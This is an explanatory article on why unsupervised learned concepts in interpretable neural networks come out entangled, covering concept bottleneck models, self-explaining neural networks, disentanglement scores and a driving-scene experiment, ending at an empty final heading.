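# Separating human-understandable concepts without labels, and why learned concepts come out mixed

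## What does it mean for a learned concept to be entangled?

In *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) trained a neural network to choose driving actions from street images. One of the internal variables it learned without labels responded to a traffic sign, to traffic signals and to the cars ahead, which a person would name separately. Sawada and Nakamura described separating them without labels as an open problem.

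In this literature, a *concept* is a property or thing that a person can recognise and name, such as a red light, a beak or a striped texture. Researchers also use the word for the variable inside a network that they take to represent such a thing, but *learned concept* is clearer. A learned concept is *entangled* when it does not correspond to one nameable thing. Entanglement matters most when somebody has to check a machine's reasons. *Interpretable machine learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system malfunctions and causes a crash, with no explanation available afterwards. If one of the system's variables mixed red lights with stationary cars, an investigator could use it to partly explain why the car had braked, but could not tell which of the two it had braked for.

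### Units and directions

An image enters a network as a grid of pixel values. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before it and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, the *activation function*, which in many networks just replaces negative values with zero. Each resulting number is called a *unit*. Networks built for images reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so a unit in these networks (often called a "filter") produces a map of values showing where it responds. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is right often enough. It doesn't assign meanings to the units in between, though many of them acquire one.

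The values of all the units in a layer place an image at a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction that doesn't follow a single axis corresponds to a weighted combination of units, and researchers call a direction a *concept vector* when they use it to represent a concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, computed such vectors for AlexNet, an early image classifier. Without changing the trained network, they showed it pictures in which people had outlined the concept, and learned one weight per filter so that the weighted sum marked the right pixels. Adding and subtracting these vectors roughly combines their meanings. "Grass" minus "green" plus "blue" came out closest to "sky", though with a cosine similarity of only 0.17, where 1 would mean the same direction.

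### Labelled and unsupervised concepts

The most direct way to make a learned concept mean what people want is to train it on labels. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave this design its current name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A *concept bottleneck model* has the form f(g(x)), where g turns an input x into a short list of concept values and f makes the prediction from that list alone. In their medical example, g estimates from an X-ray whether the joint has bone spurs, among other signs, and f turns those estimates into a severity grade for arthritis. Designers can train the two parts one after the other or together. Training them together minimises the prediction error plus λ times the concept error, where the designer chooses λ.

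Sawada and Nakamura point out that the number of labelled concepts sets the width of the bottleneck, so a short list reduces accuracy. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, add that when a task depends on information outside the list, the model either predicts badly or lets the missing information leak into the concept values as "impurities". Even a labelled concept can therefore end up entangled. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper on organising such bottlenecks, recounts that models trained on paired images and text, above all CLIP, have removed the need to annotate every picture. These models still need a list of concept names, though.

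An *unsupervised concept* is one that a network learns without any label for what the concept should stand for. The network may still have labels for its task, such as "stop" or "left". The concept's content has to come from something else, often a method borrowed from the *autoencoder*, a network in two halves. An encoder compresses the input into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. This rewards a code for keeping information but not for keeping two things in separate units, since a decoder can learn to undo a mixture. Training also favours whatever changes the picture most. Kazhdan and colleagues trained a partly supervised autoencoder on pictures of simple shapes and found that it learned the other concepts markedly worse when the shapes' positions varied widely.

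### Three things called entanglement

Sometimes the word means that a single unit responds to several concepts. Rudin and colleagues reproduce an example from a standard image network, a unit that responds strongly both to dining tables and to Greek-style buildings. Fong and Vedaldi found a milder case in AlexNet, a filter that picks out the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Whether to count that as three concepts or as one, "animal torso", depends on the vocabulary one brings to it. Sharing was common in their data. About 15% of the filters in AlexNet's first layer were each the best single filter for at least 20 concepts. Some of this was bound to happen, because the test had nearly eleven concepts for every filter in that layer. (Networks can also store more concepts than they have units by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.)

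A single concept can also be spread over several units. A network might record which way a car is facing as two numbers, the sine and the cosine of the angle. Either number alone generally leaves two possible headings, so both are needed to determine the direction. Fong and Vedaldi measured how often something like this happens by comparing the best single filter for each concept with a weighted combination of all the filters in the layer. The combination marked out where a concept appeared at least as well as the single filter for 92% of concepts in the first layer and 76% in the fifth. When the task was to decide whether a picture contained the concept, accuracy levelled off at around 15 filters for scenes and by about 50 for most other categories. The combination did worse mostly on very small objects or concepts with few training examples, so the advantage of combining filters is probably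 somewhat larger than those percentages suggest.

A rotation of two factors produces both kinds of mixing at once. A *factor* is one of the underlying variables that researchers assume generated the data. Take two of them, an object's redness r and its size s, each scaled to have mean zero and variance one, and suppose that the network's two units are

u₁ = (r + s)/√2 and u₂ = (r − s)/√2.

The first unit is high for objects that are red and large, the second for objects that are red and small, and neither tracks redness or size alone. Redness and size can still be recovered exactly, because r = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and s = (u₁ − u₂)/√2. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, call such a code linearly entangled. It still has a concept vector for each concept, but these vectors do not lie along the axes.

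Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether human concepts line up with a network's axes more than with other directions. They counted how many distinct concepts were matched by individual units among the 256 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in a version trained to recognise places. When they applied a random rotation to the 256 values and counted again, the number fell by 80%, although the rotated layer held the same information and a following layer could reverse the rotation. So the axes are special to some degree. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) points to the activation function as the cause. Rotation also lowered the count in an ordinary ResNet-50, a later image classifier, but not in a version without the activation function at that point. This explanation is plausible because the function acts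 on each unit separately, which sets the axes apart from other directions. However, the altered networks also had far fewer matching units before rotation.

A unit that matches a label may still respond to other concepts. Bau and colleagues counted a match whenever the overlap between the region where a unit responded most strongly and the labelled region exceeded 4% of their combined area, which is a low threshold. They also gave each unit only its best-scoring label, even if it passed the threshold for several.

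### Separate and understandable

A representation is *disentangled* when each unit tracks one factor and each factor has one unit, so a representation can be disentangled without being understandable to people. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of methods for locating concepts in networks, observes that unsupervised disentanglement methods look for independent factors, which need not align with human meanings, while the concepts people use are often not independent. Beds and lamps, for example, turn up in the same rooms. Rudin and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why methods built on statistical independence work on faces and single objects but fail on whole scenes. They also give an example of separation without meaning, in which a network that breaks images into parts was trained on photographs of house numbers. It learned stroke-like templates that people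 could not interpret, and missed the digits.

There may be no single correct set of factors to recover. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities, which are ambient temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance together determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code with units for only temperature and current therefore loses no information, but a code with a unit for each of the four quantities is equally correct. Which is better depends on the intended use, so it can't be determined by inspecting the codes alone.

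More disentangled representations do seem to be easier for people to understand. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) found no earlier work comparing disentanglement scores with human understanding, so they built a test, described in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Participants saw two instances, such as two images, and tried to turn the first into the second using controls that each changed one unit of the first one's code. Someone who understands what each control does should manage this quickly. On synthetic data, performance distinguished models built from the true factors from ordinary autoencoders more reliably than simpler quizzes did. Methods known to disentangle synthetic data better also made the task easier for people on real handwritten digits. However, these are small pictures of single objects, which are much simpler than street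 scenes.

### Putting a number on the match

The two usual scores compare the units with the true factors. The experimenter therefore has to know those factors, so the scores are mostly limited to synthetic data.

Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed the *DCI score* in 2018. The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, set out the formulas. One trains a predictor, called a probe, to recover each factor from the units. Then one tabulates how much each unit contributed to predicting each factor, scaled so that every factor's column adds up to 1. For two units and two factors, a one-to-one match looks like this:

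| | Redness | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 |

A unit's disentanglement is 1 − H, where H is the entropy of its row after the row is rescaled to add up to 1. If the rescaled entries are p₁ and p₂, then H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂), which measures how evenly the row is spread. (With K factors the logarithm has base K, and 0 log 0 counts as 0.) Here the first row is (1, 0), so H = 0 and the unit scores 1. The second unit also scores 1. The overall score, D, is the average over units, weighted by their share of the total importance, so it is 1 too. Completeness, C, applies the same calculation to the columns and is also 1. Informativeness, I, is one minus the probe's error. Swapping the two units would move the ones to the other diagonal without changing any score.

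For the rotated code, the probe needs u₁ and u₂ equally to recover either factor. Every entry in the table becomes 0.5, each row has an entropy of 1, and D and C drop to 0 while I stays at 1. D falls quickly even with partial mixing. With 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 off it, D is only 0.53. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticizes the use of entropy for much the same reason. It argues that a unit that reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly should score high, but such a code gets 0.6 in its counterexample. When a paper reports a single DCI score, that score is usually D.

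The *mean correlation coefficient*, or MCC, doesn't use a probe. It is the average absolute correlation between units and factors when they are paired one-to-one to make that average as high as possible. Suppose unit 1 correlates 0.1 with redness and −0.9 with size, and unit 2 correlates 0.8 with redness and 0.1 with size. Pairing unit 1 with redness and unit 2 with size gives an average of 0.1. Swapping the pairs gives 0.85, which is the MCC. A perfect one-to-one match scores 1. In the rotated code, every absolute correlation is 1/√2, so the MCC is 0.71. That looks fairly close to a perfect match, even though the same code scored zero on D.

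*ICE-BeeM* (2020) studies models whose factors are *identifiable*, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions fix them uniquely, up to order and scale. It also uses the MCC to compare the codes from two training runs of one model, which doesn't require the true factors. A consistently high value means that the random starting point made little difference. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than agreement with the true factors, because both runs can learn the same mixture.

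Joshi and colleagues tested both scores on codes they built by hand, so any wrong result came from the score rather than from training. When the true factors were strongly correlated, the MCC of an entangled code reached as high as 0.97, while D fell close to zero for almost any linear mixing. With half as many units as test samples, a code of random numbers got an MCC of 0.83. The MCC also stayed at 1 when a code left out some factors but got the rest right. Of these problems, correlation is the most worrying for a driving model, because red lights and stopped cars often appear together.

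### What Rudin and colleagues ask for

Rudin and colleagues include "complete or even partial" unsupervised disentanglement among ten grand challenges for interpretable machine learning. In their view, all the signal about a concept in a given layer should pass through one unit. If researchers have labels, they can choose the concept and train the unit to carry it. Without labels, they don't choose the concept, but it "must still be an actual concept in the existing universe of concepts". Meeting the challenge therefore requires concepts that are both separate and meaningful to humans, and the formulas for D and MCC don't include the second requirement.

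Separating concepts without labels is useful in two different situations. In photographs of everyday scenes, people could name most of the concepts, but there are too many to label. Existing labels cover only what an earlier task needed, so datasets mark objects but not the lighting or the style of the furniture. In materials science, the concepts don't have names yet. A network might predict whether a material blocks certain frequencies of vibration from the layout of its stiff and soft parts, and researchers would hope to learn from the network's units which patterns are responsible.

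The survey calls for networks that learn objects and their parts from realistic photographs. When it came out, methods could do this convincingly for synthetic scenes of geometric shapes or digits, but none had succeeded on a collection like ImageNet. The survey also calls for adapting architectures that assume a picture consists of separate objects to fields where that assumption fails. For example, a material's properties may depend on many patterns jointly.

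They also want a way to measure success. For everyday images, one can withhold some known labels and check whether the units recover them, although this test gives no credit to a network that discovers a real concept nobody annotated. The materials have no labels to withhold, and asking an expert may not help, because in many cases materials scientists do not know the key patterns either.

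## How does a self-explaining network learn concepts without labels?

The unlabelled concepts in Sawada and Nakamura's driving model come from a modified version of the *self-explaining neural network*, or SENN, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). Most methods of the time explained a network only after training, by probing it or approximating it from outside. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showed that adding a little noise to a picture of a digit could visibly change such explanations while changing the predicted probability by at most 0.0001. In a SENN, the explanation is the set of numbers that the network adds up to make its prediction.

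### From a linear model to a SENN

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. People can read such a model because each input is something that somebody measured, and each weight gives the size and direction of that input's effect. Adding the effects also keeps them apart. SENN keeps the addition but lets the weights vary from one input to the next, and it replaces the raw inputs with a small number k of learned concepts:

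f(x) = θ(x)ᵀc(x) = θ₁(x)c₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)cₖ(x)

Here x is an image and f(x) is the score for one possible answer, such as "stop". The *concept encoder* c is a network that turns the image into k numbers, one per concept. A second network, θ, takes the same image and produces a weight for each concept, with a separate set of weights for each possible answer. A third network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the concept values and is needed only during training.

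*Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) had already used a network to choose the weights of a linear model. In one example, the linear model classified households as poor or not poor from survey answers, with weights that depended on a satellite image of the area. The survey answers had names from the start, whereas a SENN has to learn the quantities it weights.

Here is a prediction with three concepts. All the numbers are invented.

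| | Value c | Weight θ for "stop" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Concept 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Concept 3 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

The score for "stop" is 1.8 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 1.6, and most of it comes from concept 1. Concept 3 lowers the score even though its weight is positive, because its value is negative. A concept's contribution is therefore more informative than its weight alone. For another image, θ might give concept 1 a weight of 0.3, so the same value of 0.9 would add only 0.27.

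Readers can't tell from the table what concept 1 is. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three requirements for learned concepts. *Fidelity* means the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input. *Diversity* means a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent each input. *Grounding* means a person can understand each concept immediately. For fidelity, they trained the encoder as half of an autoencoder. For diversity, they made the concept values sparse, so that most are at or near zero for any one image.

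The training objective has no term for grounding. Instead, after training, researchers collect the few images that give a concept its highest values and look for what they have in common. In a blog post called *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, four graduate students who rebuilt SENN from scratch object that this choice is arbitrary, because the images with the lowest values would be just as legitimate and could suggest a different reading of the same concept.

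### The loss, term by term

Training adjusts all three networks to minimise a total penalty, the *loss*. The formula in the original paper has three terms and leaves sparsity to the surrounding text. The students' version makes sparsity a separate term, and Sawada and Nakamura give the sum of absolute values as the original sparsity penalty. With that included, the loss for one image is

L = L_class + α·L_rec + γ·L_sparse + λ·L_stab

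where the designer chooses α, γ and λ.

| Term | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | L_class(f(x), y) | Predictions that differ from the task label y |
| Reconstruction | L_rec(x, x̂) | Differences between the image x and the decoder's version x̂ |
| Sparsity | \|c₁(x)\| + … + \|cₖ(x)\| | Having many or large concept values at once |
| Stability | ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖ | Changes in the score that come from changes in the weights |

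The classification term makes the predictions accurate. It depends only on the total score, so it does not directly influence how the network divides that total among concepts.

Reconstruction forces the code to keep information about the picture but, as in any autoencoder, doesn't force it to keep that information in separate units. Another student review, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, points out that some of the information may be useless for the task. For example, the slant of a handwritten 7 helps the decoder redraw the picture but is little help in identifying the digit. A small code also can't hold all the information in a picture. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) compared SENN with their own model, which represents each concept with a whole vector instead of one number.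 SENN's reconstruction error was higher on six of seven image datasets and equal on the other.

The stability term uses the gradient ∇f(x), which lists how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. It also uses J(x), the *Jacobian* of the concept encoder, which is a table with one row per concept and one column per pixel. Each entry is how fast that concept's value changes as that pixel gets brighter. For 20 concepts and a 28-by-28-pixel digit, the table has 20 rows and 784 columns. Multiplying each row by its concept's weight and adding the rows gives θᵀJ, which is how fast the score would change with each pixel if the weights stayed fixed.

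Suppose, again with invented numbers, that brightening one pixel raises concept 1 at a rate of 0.2 and leaves the other concepts alone. With concept 1's weight fixed at 2.0, the score should rise at a rate of 0.4. If it actually rises at 0.7, the remaining 0.3 must come from changes in the weights. The product rule gives this in general:

∇f = θᵀJ + cᵀJ_θ

where J_θ is the same kind of table for the weights. Subtracting θᵀJ leaves cᵀJ_θ, and the stability term penalises its size. A low penalty means that, near each training image, the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed weights. This makes it reasonable to read the weights as the importance of each concept, whatever the concepts are. The penalty doesn't require the concept values themselves to be stable, and Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, altered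 a picture of a 9 so that its concept values resembled those of a 2 while the prediction stayed the same and the weights barely moved.

### When the weights do all the work

Suppose the encoder ignores the image and always outputs c = (1, 1, 1). The prediction is then θ₁(x) + θ₂(x) + θ₃(x). Since θ is a neural network, this sum can be as accurate as any ordinary classifier of similar size. The explanation would list the same three concept values for every image, and only θ would use the image to make the prediction.

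The classification term does not prevent the concepts from being constant, because the predictions can still be excellent. Sparsity doesn't either, since the constant values can be tiny if the weights are large enough to compensate. Reconstruction does prevent it, because a decoder that receives the same code for every image can only produce the same picture. Under a squared-error penalty, its best choice is the average of the training images. Stability also discourages constant concepts. When the concepts never change, every entry of J is zero, so the penalty becomes the size of ∇f, which is zero only where the score doesn't respond to the image.

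A less obvious version also satisfies the reconstruction term. Suppose concepts 1 and 2 encode the image for the decoder but have zero weight in the prediction, while concept 3 always equals 1 and its weight θ₃(x) is a complete classifier. The prediction still doesn't depend on the concepts that describe the image. Only the stability term penalizes this arrangement, and the penalty is again the size of ∇f. That penalty would be small for a classifier whose score is nearly flat around the training images and changes steeply between them, and with λ at zero there would be no penalty.

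The paper's formal definition of a self-explaining model is weaker than the penalty here. It requires that, near any input, the weights change by at most some constant multiple of the change in the concept values. If every concept is constant, the weights can't change either, which excludes the original failure. But in the less obvious version, concepts 1 and 2 change with the image, so θ₃ may change with them.

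Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wrote that without constraints, a linear model with input-dependent weights is "surely no more interpretable" than any deep network. An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which published their paper, thought that the problem remained even with the constraint. The reviewer argued that the design just moves the uninterpretable part into θ, and that the stability condition makes the model readable only in a very small region around each input. The criticism of θ is partly fair, because a SENN shows which weights it used for an image but not why θ produced them. That may satisfy someone who wants to know why one image was classified as it was, but not someone who wants a rule covering all images.

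### Why a mixture costs almost nothing

Ruling out constant concepts still leaves the network free to mix them. Take the invented prediction above and replace concepts 1 and 2 with their sum and difference:

u = c₁ + c₂ = 1.0 and v = c₁ − c₂ = 0.8

If the weights become 1.5 for u and 0.5 for v, the score is 1.5 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.6, the same as before. The decoder also loses no information, because it can undo the mixture. But the explanation changes. If concept 1 stood for a red light and concept 2 for stationary cars, the red light would account for nearly the whole score in the original table. In the new version, the largest contribution comes from a unit that responds to both.

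This works for any linear mixture that can be undone. Write the mixture as a matrix A, so that the new concepts are Ac, and multiply the old weights by the transposed inverse of A. The prediction becomes

θᵀA⁻¹Ac = θᵀc

and the classification term doesn't change. The decoder can apply A⁻¹ before doing what it did before, so the reconstruction term doesn't change. The Jacobian of the new concepts is AJ, and θᵀA⁻¹AJ = θᵀJ, so the stability term doesn't change. For these three terms the clean concepts and the mixture are exactly tied. Researchers have proved much more general results of this kind. It doesn't help to demand that different inputs always get different codes, a common condition according to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026), because an invertible mixture meets it whenever the original code does.

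Sparsity is the only term that can distinguish the original concepts from the mixture. In the example, the absolute values of the original concepts add up to 1.5 and those of the mixture to 2.3, so the mixture has a larger penalty. But the network can halve u and v and double their weights, and the decoder can compensate for the change of scale. The mixture's sum then drops to 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.4, which is less than for the original concepts. The network can therefore reduce the penalty just by shrinking the values, unless something else in the training fixes their scale.

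With the scale fixed, whether sparsity favours separating two concepts depends on how often they occur together. Suppose each concept has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, and compare the separate code, c₁ and c₂, with the rotated code, (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2. When only one concept is present, the sparsity penalty is 1 for the separate code and 0.71 + 0.71, or about 1.41, for the rotated code. When both are present, the penalty is 2 for the separate code but still about 1.41 for the rotated code, because its second unit is zero. The average penalty is therefore lower for the rotated code, which mixes the concepts, if both are present in more than about 41% of the images that contain either. Below that threshold, sparsity favours the separate code.

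The students who rebuilt SENN similarly noted that, for digits, allowing only a few concepts to be active per image does not stop one of them from representing both thickness and roundness. Diversity requires concepts to be few and non-overlapping, but sparsity directly affects only how many are active.

### The original experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested SENN on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and tabular data. The tabular data included several standard benchmarks and the COMPAS dataset, which pairs information about defendants with a company's scores for their risk of reoffending. For the tabular data, the "concepts" were the input columns, so those results concern the weights and not how the network learns concepts.

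Accuracy held up reasonably well. On digits it was 99.11% with no stability penalty and 98.7% at the strongest setting they tried. On CIFAR-10 it was 78.56%, which they described as on par for models of that size. On COMPAS, SENN reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression. They concluded that interpretability and performance might not really conflict. Later results with larger networks are less favourable. In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues retrained SENN with a ResNet-18 encoder and compared it with a model that predicts through an ordinary ResNet-18 and learns its concepts on a side branch. On CIFAR-10, SENN scored 84.5% and the other model 91.7%. Across four datasets, including the much larger ImageNet, SENN was between four and seven percentage points behind.

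Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola inspected examples to judge whether the concepts were understandable. The network had only a handful of concepts for ten digits, so each concept had to cover what they called "meta-types". They read concept 3 as diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in 7s, and concept 4 as stylised 2s. The students looked at the same published pictures and saw concept 3 as a horizontal dash and a diagonal stroke. It is hard to tell from a grid of pictures whether that is one concept or two. The CIFAR-10 concepts mostly reflected dominant colours and patterns, such as stripes. This helped find one error, where the explanation suggested that the network had mistaken a deer for a ship because of the blue background.

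They also checked whether the weights reflected real importance. They set each concept's weight to zero in turn, measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and correlated these drops with the weights. This is a sensible test of the weights, but it can't detect entanglement, because removing a term from a sum changes the score by exactly that term's contribution, whether the concept is clean or a mixture.

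To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched near each input for the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the features or concepts it weights. By this measure, SENN was much more stable than the alternatives. For one digit shown on their conference poster, they reported 0.01 for SENN and between 0.91 and 6.23 for six other methods. These figures are not quite comparable, because the other methods' are relative to changes in pixels and SENN's are relative to changes in its own concepts. Multiplying every concept by ten and dividing every weight by ten would make SENN's figure a hundred times smaller without changing any prediction.

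The students who tried to reproduce the work got similar accuracy on digits and COMPAS, but a stronger stability penalty reduced accuracy considerably more than the original paper had reported. They also struggled to find examples whose explanations made sense, and the ones they found were not typical. They cautioned that many factors could explain the difference, so this is evidence that good explanations are hard to get with SENN, not that the original examples were wrong.

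None of the original experiments measured diversity. The paper does not score the overlap between concepts, compare the concepts with known factors, or have people try to use the explanations. Later work added some of these evaluations. For instance, *Q-SENN* (2023) reports a score for how little the five most heavily weighted features overlap within an image.

The pictures were also simple. A digit image or CIFAR-10 photograph usually shows one main object, so these datasets hardly test whether a network can separate things that appear together, such as signals and cars in a street. Two NeurIPS reviewers had asked for harder data. Larger images also require more computation and memory, because the Jacobian gains a column for every added pixel value and the decoder must produce a larger picture. Sawada and Nakamura could not run the original SENN on their street scenes with a single 32-gigabyte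 graphics processor, so they replaced the decoder and computed the Jacobian from a smaller intermediate layer.

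## What did the driving experiment find?

Sawada and Nakamura modified SENN to improve concept bottleneck models, which lose accuracy when a dataset has few labelled concepts. They added unsupervised concepts to the same layer as the labelled ones. They compared this to human judgement, which combines reasons people can state with know-how they can't put into words.

### The combined model

The concept layer is one list, c(x), with the labelled concepts first and the unsupervised ones after them. The prediction is the SENN formula, θ(x)ᵀc(x), applied to the whole list, so both kinds of concept contribute to the score in the same way. The loss is

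L = L_class + α·L_dis + β·L_stab + λ·L_concept

The last term comes from the bottleneck model and penalises errors on the labelled concepts. The classification and stability terms come from SENN. L_dis replaces SENN's reconstruction term because a decoder that redraws a whole street scene needs too many parameters.

L_dis uses a small network called a *discriminator*, an idea that Sawada and Nakamura took from Hjelm and colleagues. The discriminator receives an image's concept values together with a list of features, which come either from the same image or from a different one. It should output 1 for a matching pair and 0 for a mismatched pair, and the penalty is the squared error:

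L_dis = (d(matching) − 1)² + (d(mismatched) − 0)²

If the concept values were the same for every image, the discriminator could do no better than output 0.5 each time, for a penalty of 0.5. The term therefore discourages constant concepts, as reconstruction did, but it is a weaker requirement because the concepts only need enough information to match an image with its own features. It doesn't reward separate concepts either, because the discriminator's first layer can undo any invertible linear mixture.

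The second obstacle was the Jacobian, the table of how fast each concept changes with each pixel value. A street image has 3 × 720 × 1,280 = 2,764,800 pixel values, so 30 concepts need a table of about 83 million entries. Sawada and Nakamura had the concept encoder and the weight network share one feature extractor, h, and measured how fast each concept changes with h's output instead of with the pixels. That output has 2,048 numbers, so the table shrinks to about 61,000 entries. Together the two changes cut the number of parameters to 38% of what a direct combination of SENN and a bottleneck would need.

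The new stability term is not quite equivalent to the old one. By the chain rule, the old difference is the new one multiplied by the Jacobian of h, so the old difference is zero whenever the new one is. But if the new difference is only small, the weights may still be unstable when a slight change in the pixels changes the features a lot.

### The driving data

The street images come from BDD-OIA, a dataset that Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*. They took five-second clips from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 videos recorded by drivers in the United States. They chose clips with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles, because the right action is obvious in most driving footage.

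Crowd workers marked which of four actions were possible: moving forward, stopping or slowing down, going left, and going right. Xu and colleagues merged turns with lane changes because their footage contained few chances to turn. The workers also chose from 21 explanations, such as "traffic light is green" or "obstacle: car", which Sawada and Nakamura used as their labelled concepts. An image can have several actions and several explanations. Some explanations are much more common than others, ranging from 7,805 images with a green light to 150 with "no lane on the left".

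The experiment uses only the last frame of each clip, with 16,082 images for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing. *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021) gives the same figures. Sawada and Nakamura give 16,802 for the training set, which must be a mistake, since only 16,082 brings the total to the dataset's 22,924.

### Scores on actions and concepts

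The experiment's results are *F1 scores*, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct and recall R is the share of true cases it finds. The scores below are averages over the four actions and over the 21 labelled concepts.

| Model | Concept layer | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 21 labelled | 0.610 | 0.292 |
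| Modified SENN | Unsupervised only | 0.539 | 0.098 |
| Combined model | 21 labelled, 9 unsupervised | 0.658 | 0.342 |

The combined model did best on both. Most of its advantage over the bottleneck was in the scores for going left and right, where F1 was higher by 0.07 and 0.09. The gains were 0.01 for moving forward and 0.02 for stopping. Sawada and Nakamura don't report how much the driving scores varied between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

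It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the nine extra concepts. Unlike a bottleneck, the combined model has a weight network that takes the image features directly as input, so information can reach the decision through θ without passing through any concept.

The labelled concepts improved too. Sawada and Nakamura suggest that a wider layer helps keep the labelled knowledge apart from everything else the network needs. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists their model as a remedy for leakage, which occurs when concept units carry information that doesn't belong to the concept. It's plausible that the model reduces leakage, but the experiment didn't measure it.

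Even the best concept score is low. A model with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.25 would get 0.33. The score is low partly because some labels are missing. Sawada and Nakamura show an image where the model predicted "no lane on the left", which looks right but isn't among the labels.

Xu and colleagues had trained networks on the same data to predict actions and explanations side by side, so the action didn't depend on the explanation. Their best network scored 0.718 on actions but only 0.208 on explanations. Sawada and Nakamura also list a much weaker "Global" model, which scored 0.392 on actions, as the closest to their own design. But in Xu and colleagues' paper, that is the score of a ResNet-101 baseline. The version that used only the detector's global features is a closer match, and it scored 0.679, slightly higher than the combined model. Making the decision depend on concepts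 therefore seems to have reduced accuracy a little.

### Replacing labelled bird concepts

Sawada and Nakamura ran a second set of experiments on CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They used 112 labelled concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. The combined model, with 256 concept units, misidentified 17.7% of birds, compared with 19.9% for the bottleneck. Adding just 16 unsupervised concepts to the 112 labelled ones reduced the error to 18.3%.

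They then replaced randomly chosen labelled concepts with unsupervised ones, keeping the layer at 112 units. For comparison, they removed labelled concepts from a plain bottleneck without replacing them. The bottleneck became much worse at identifying species, while the combined model's error changed only slightly.

Sawada and Nakamura checked whether the new units had relearned the missing concepts. For each known concept, they found the unit that correlated best with it and squared that correlation, then averaged the results. This average fell about as much in the combined model as in the bottleneck, where nothing had replaced the missing concepts. They concluded that the unsupervised concepts had little correlation with the labelled ones. The network could identify birds about as well as before without units for the concepts people had chosen.

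A low average doesn't show that the network failed to learn the concepts, though. If a concept is spread evenly over four uncorrelated units, its squared correlation with each is only 0.25, even when the four together determine it exactly. A test with a linear probe suggests that some spreading did occur. Sawada and Nakamura trained the probe to predict the known concepts from all 256 units of the modified SENN, which had no concept labels. The probe's error was 0.053, compared with 0.031 for the bottleneck's concept predictions. But the labels in this dataset are the same for every bird of a species, so a probe can also do well if the units only identify the species.

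### The unit for signs, signals and cars

Sawada and Nakamura published heat maps for four of the driving model's 30 concept units on two street images. The maps for the two labelled units, "obstacle: car" and "traffic light is red", highlighted reasonable areas. The other two units were unsupervised. On one image, the map for one of them highlighted a traffic sign, the traffic signals and the cars in front. Sawada and Nakamura described the unsupervised concept as "an entangled set of multiple concepts that humans can understand".

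All three things also appear among the labelled concepts. One might expect the labelled units to handle them and leave the unsupervised units for something else, but the loss doesn't require this. Suppose that a labelled unit ℓ has weight a and an unsupervised unit u has weight b. If the network replaces u with u + ℓ and changes the labelled unit's weight to a − b, the score stays the same:

(a − b)ℓ + b(u + ℓ) = aℓ + bu

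The labelled unit hasn't changed, so the concept penalty hasn't either. Labels therefore determine what the labelled units represent, but they don't keep the same information out of the other units.

Sparsity could have discouraged such mixtures, but it was weak here. Instead of penalising large values, the model keeps the k largest unsupervised values for each image and sets the rest to zero. This at least prevents the network from meeting the requirement by shrinking every value. For driving, k was 7 and there were nine unsupervised units, so the rule only ever forced two of them to zero. A network could mix several concepts in every unit and still comply. It could equally have given signs, signals and cars a unit each, so the limit didn't force the mixture. (Too few units for correlated concepts can also produce blends, an effect called feature hedging.)

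### Were the objects already separate?

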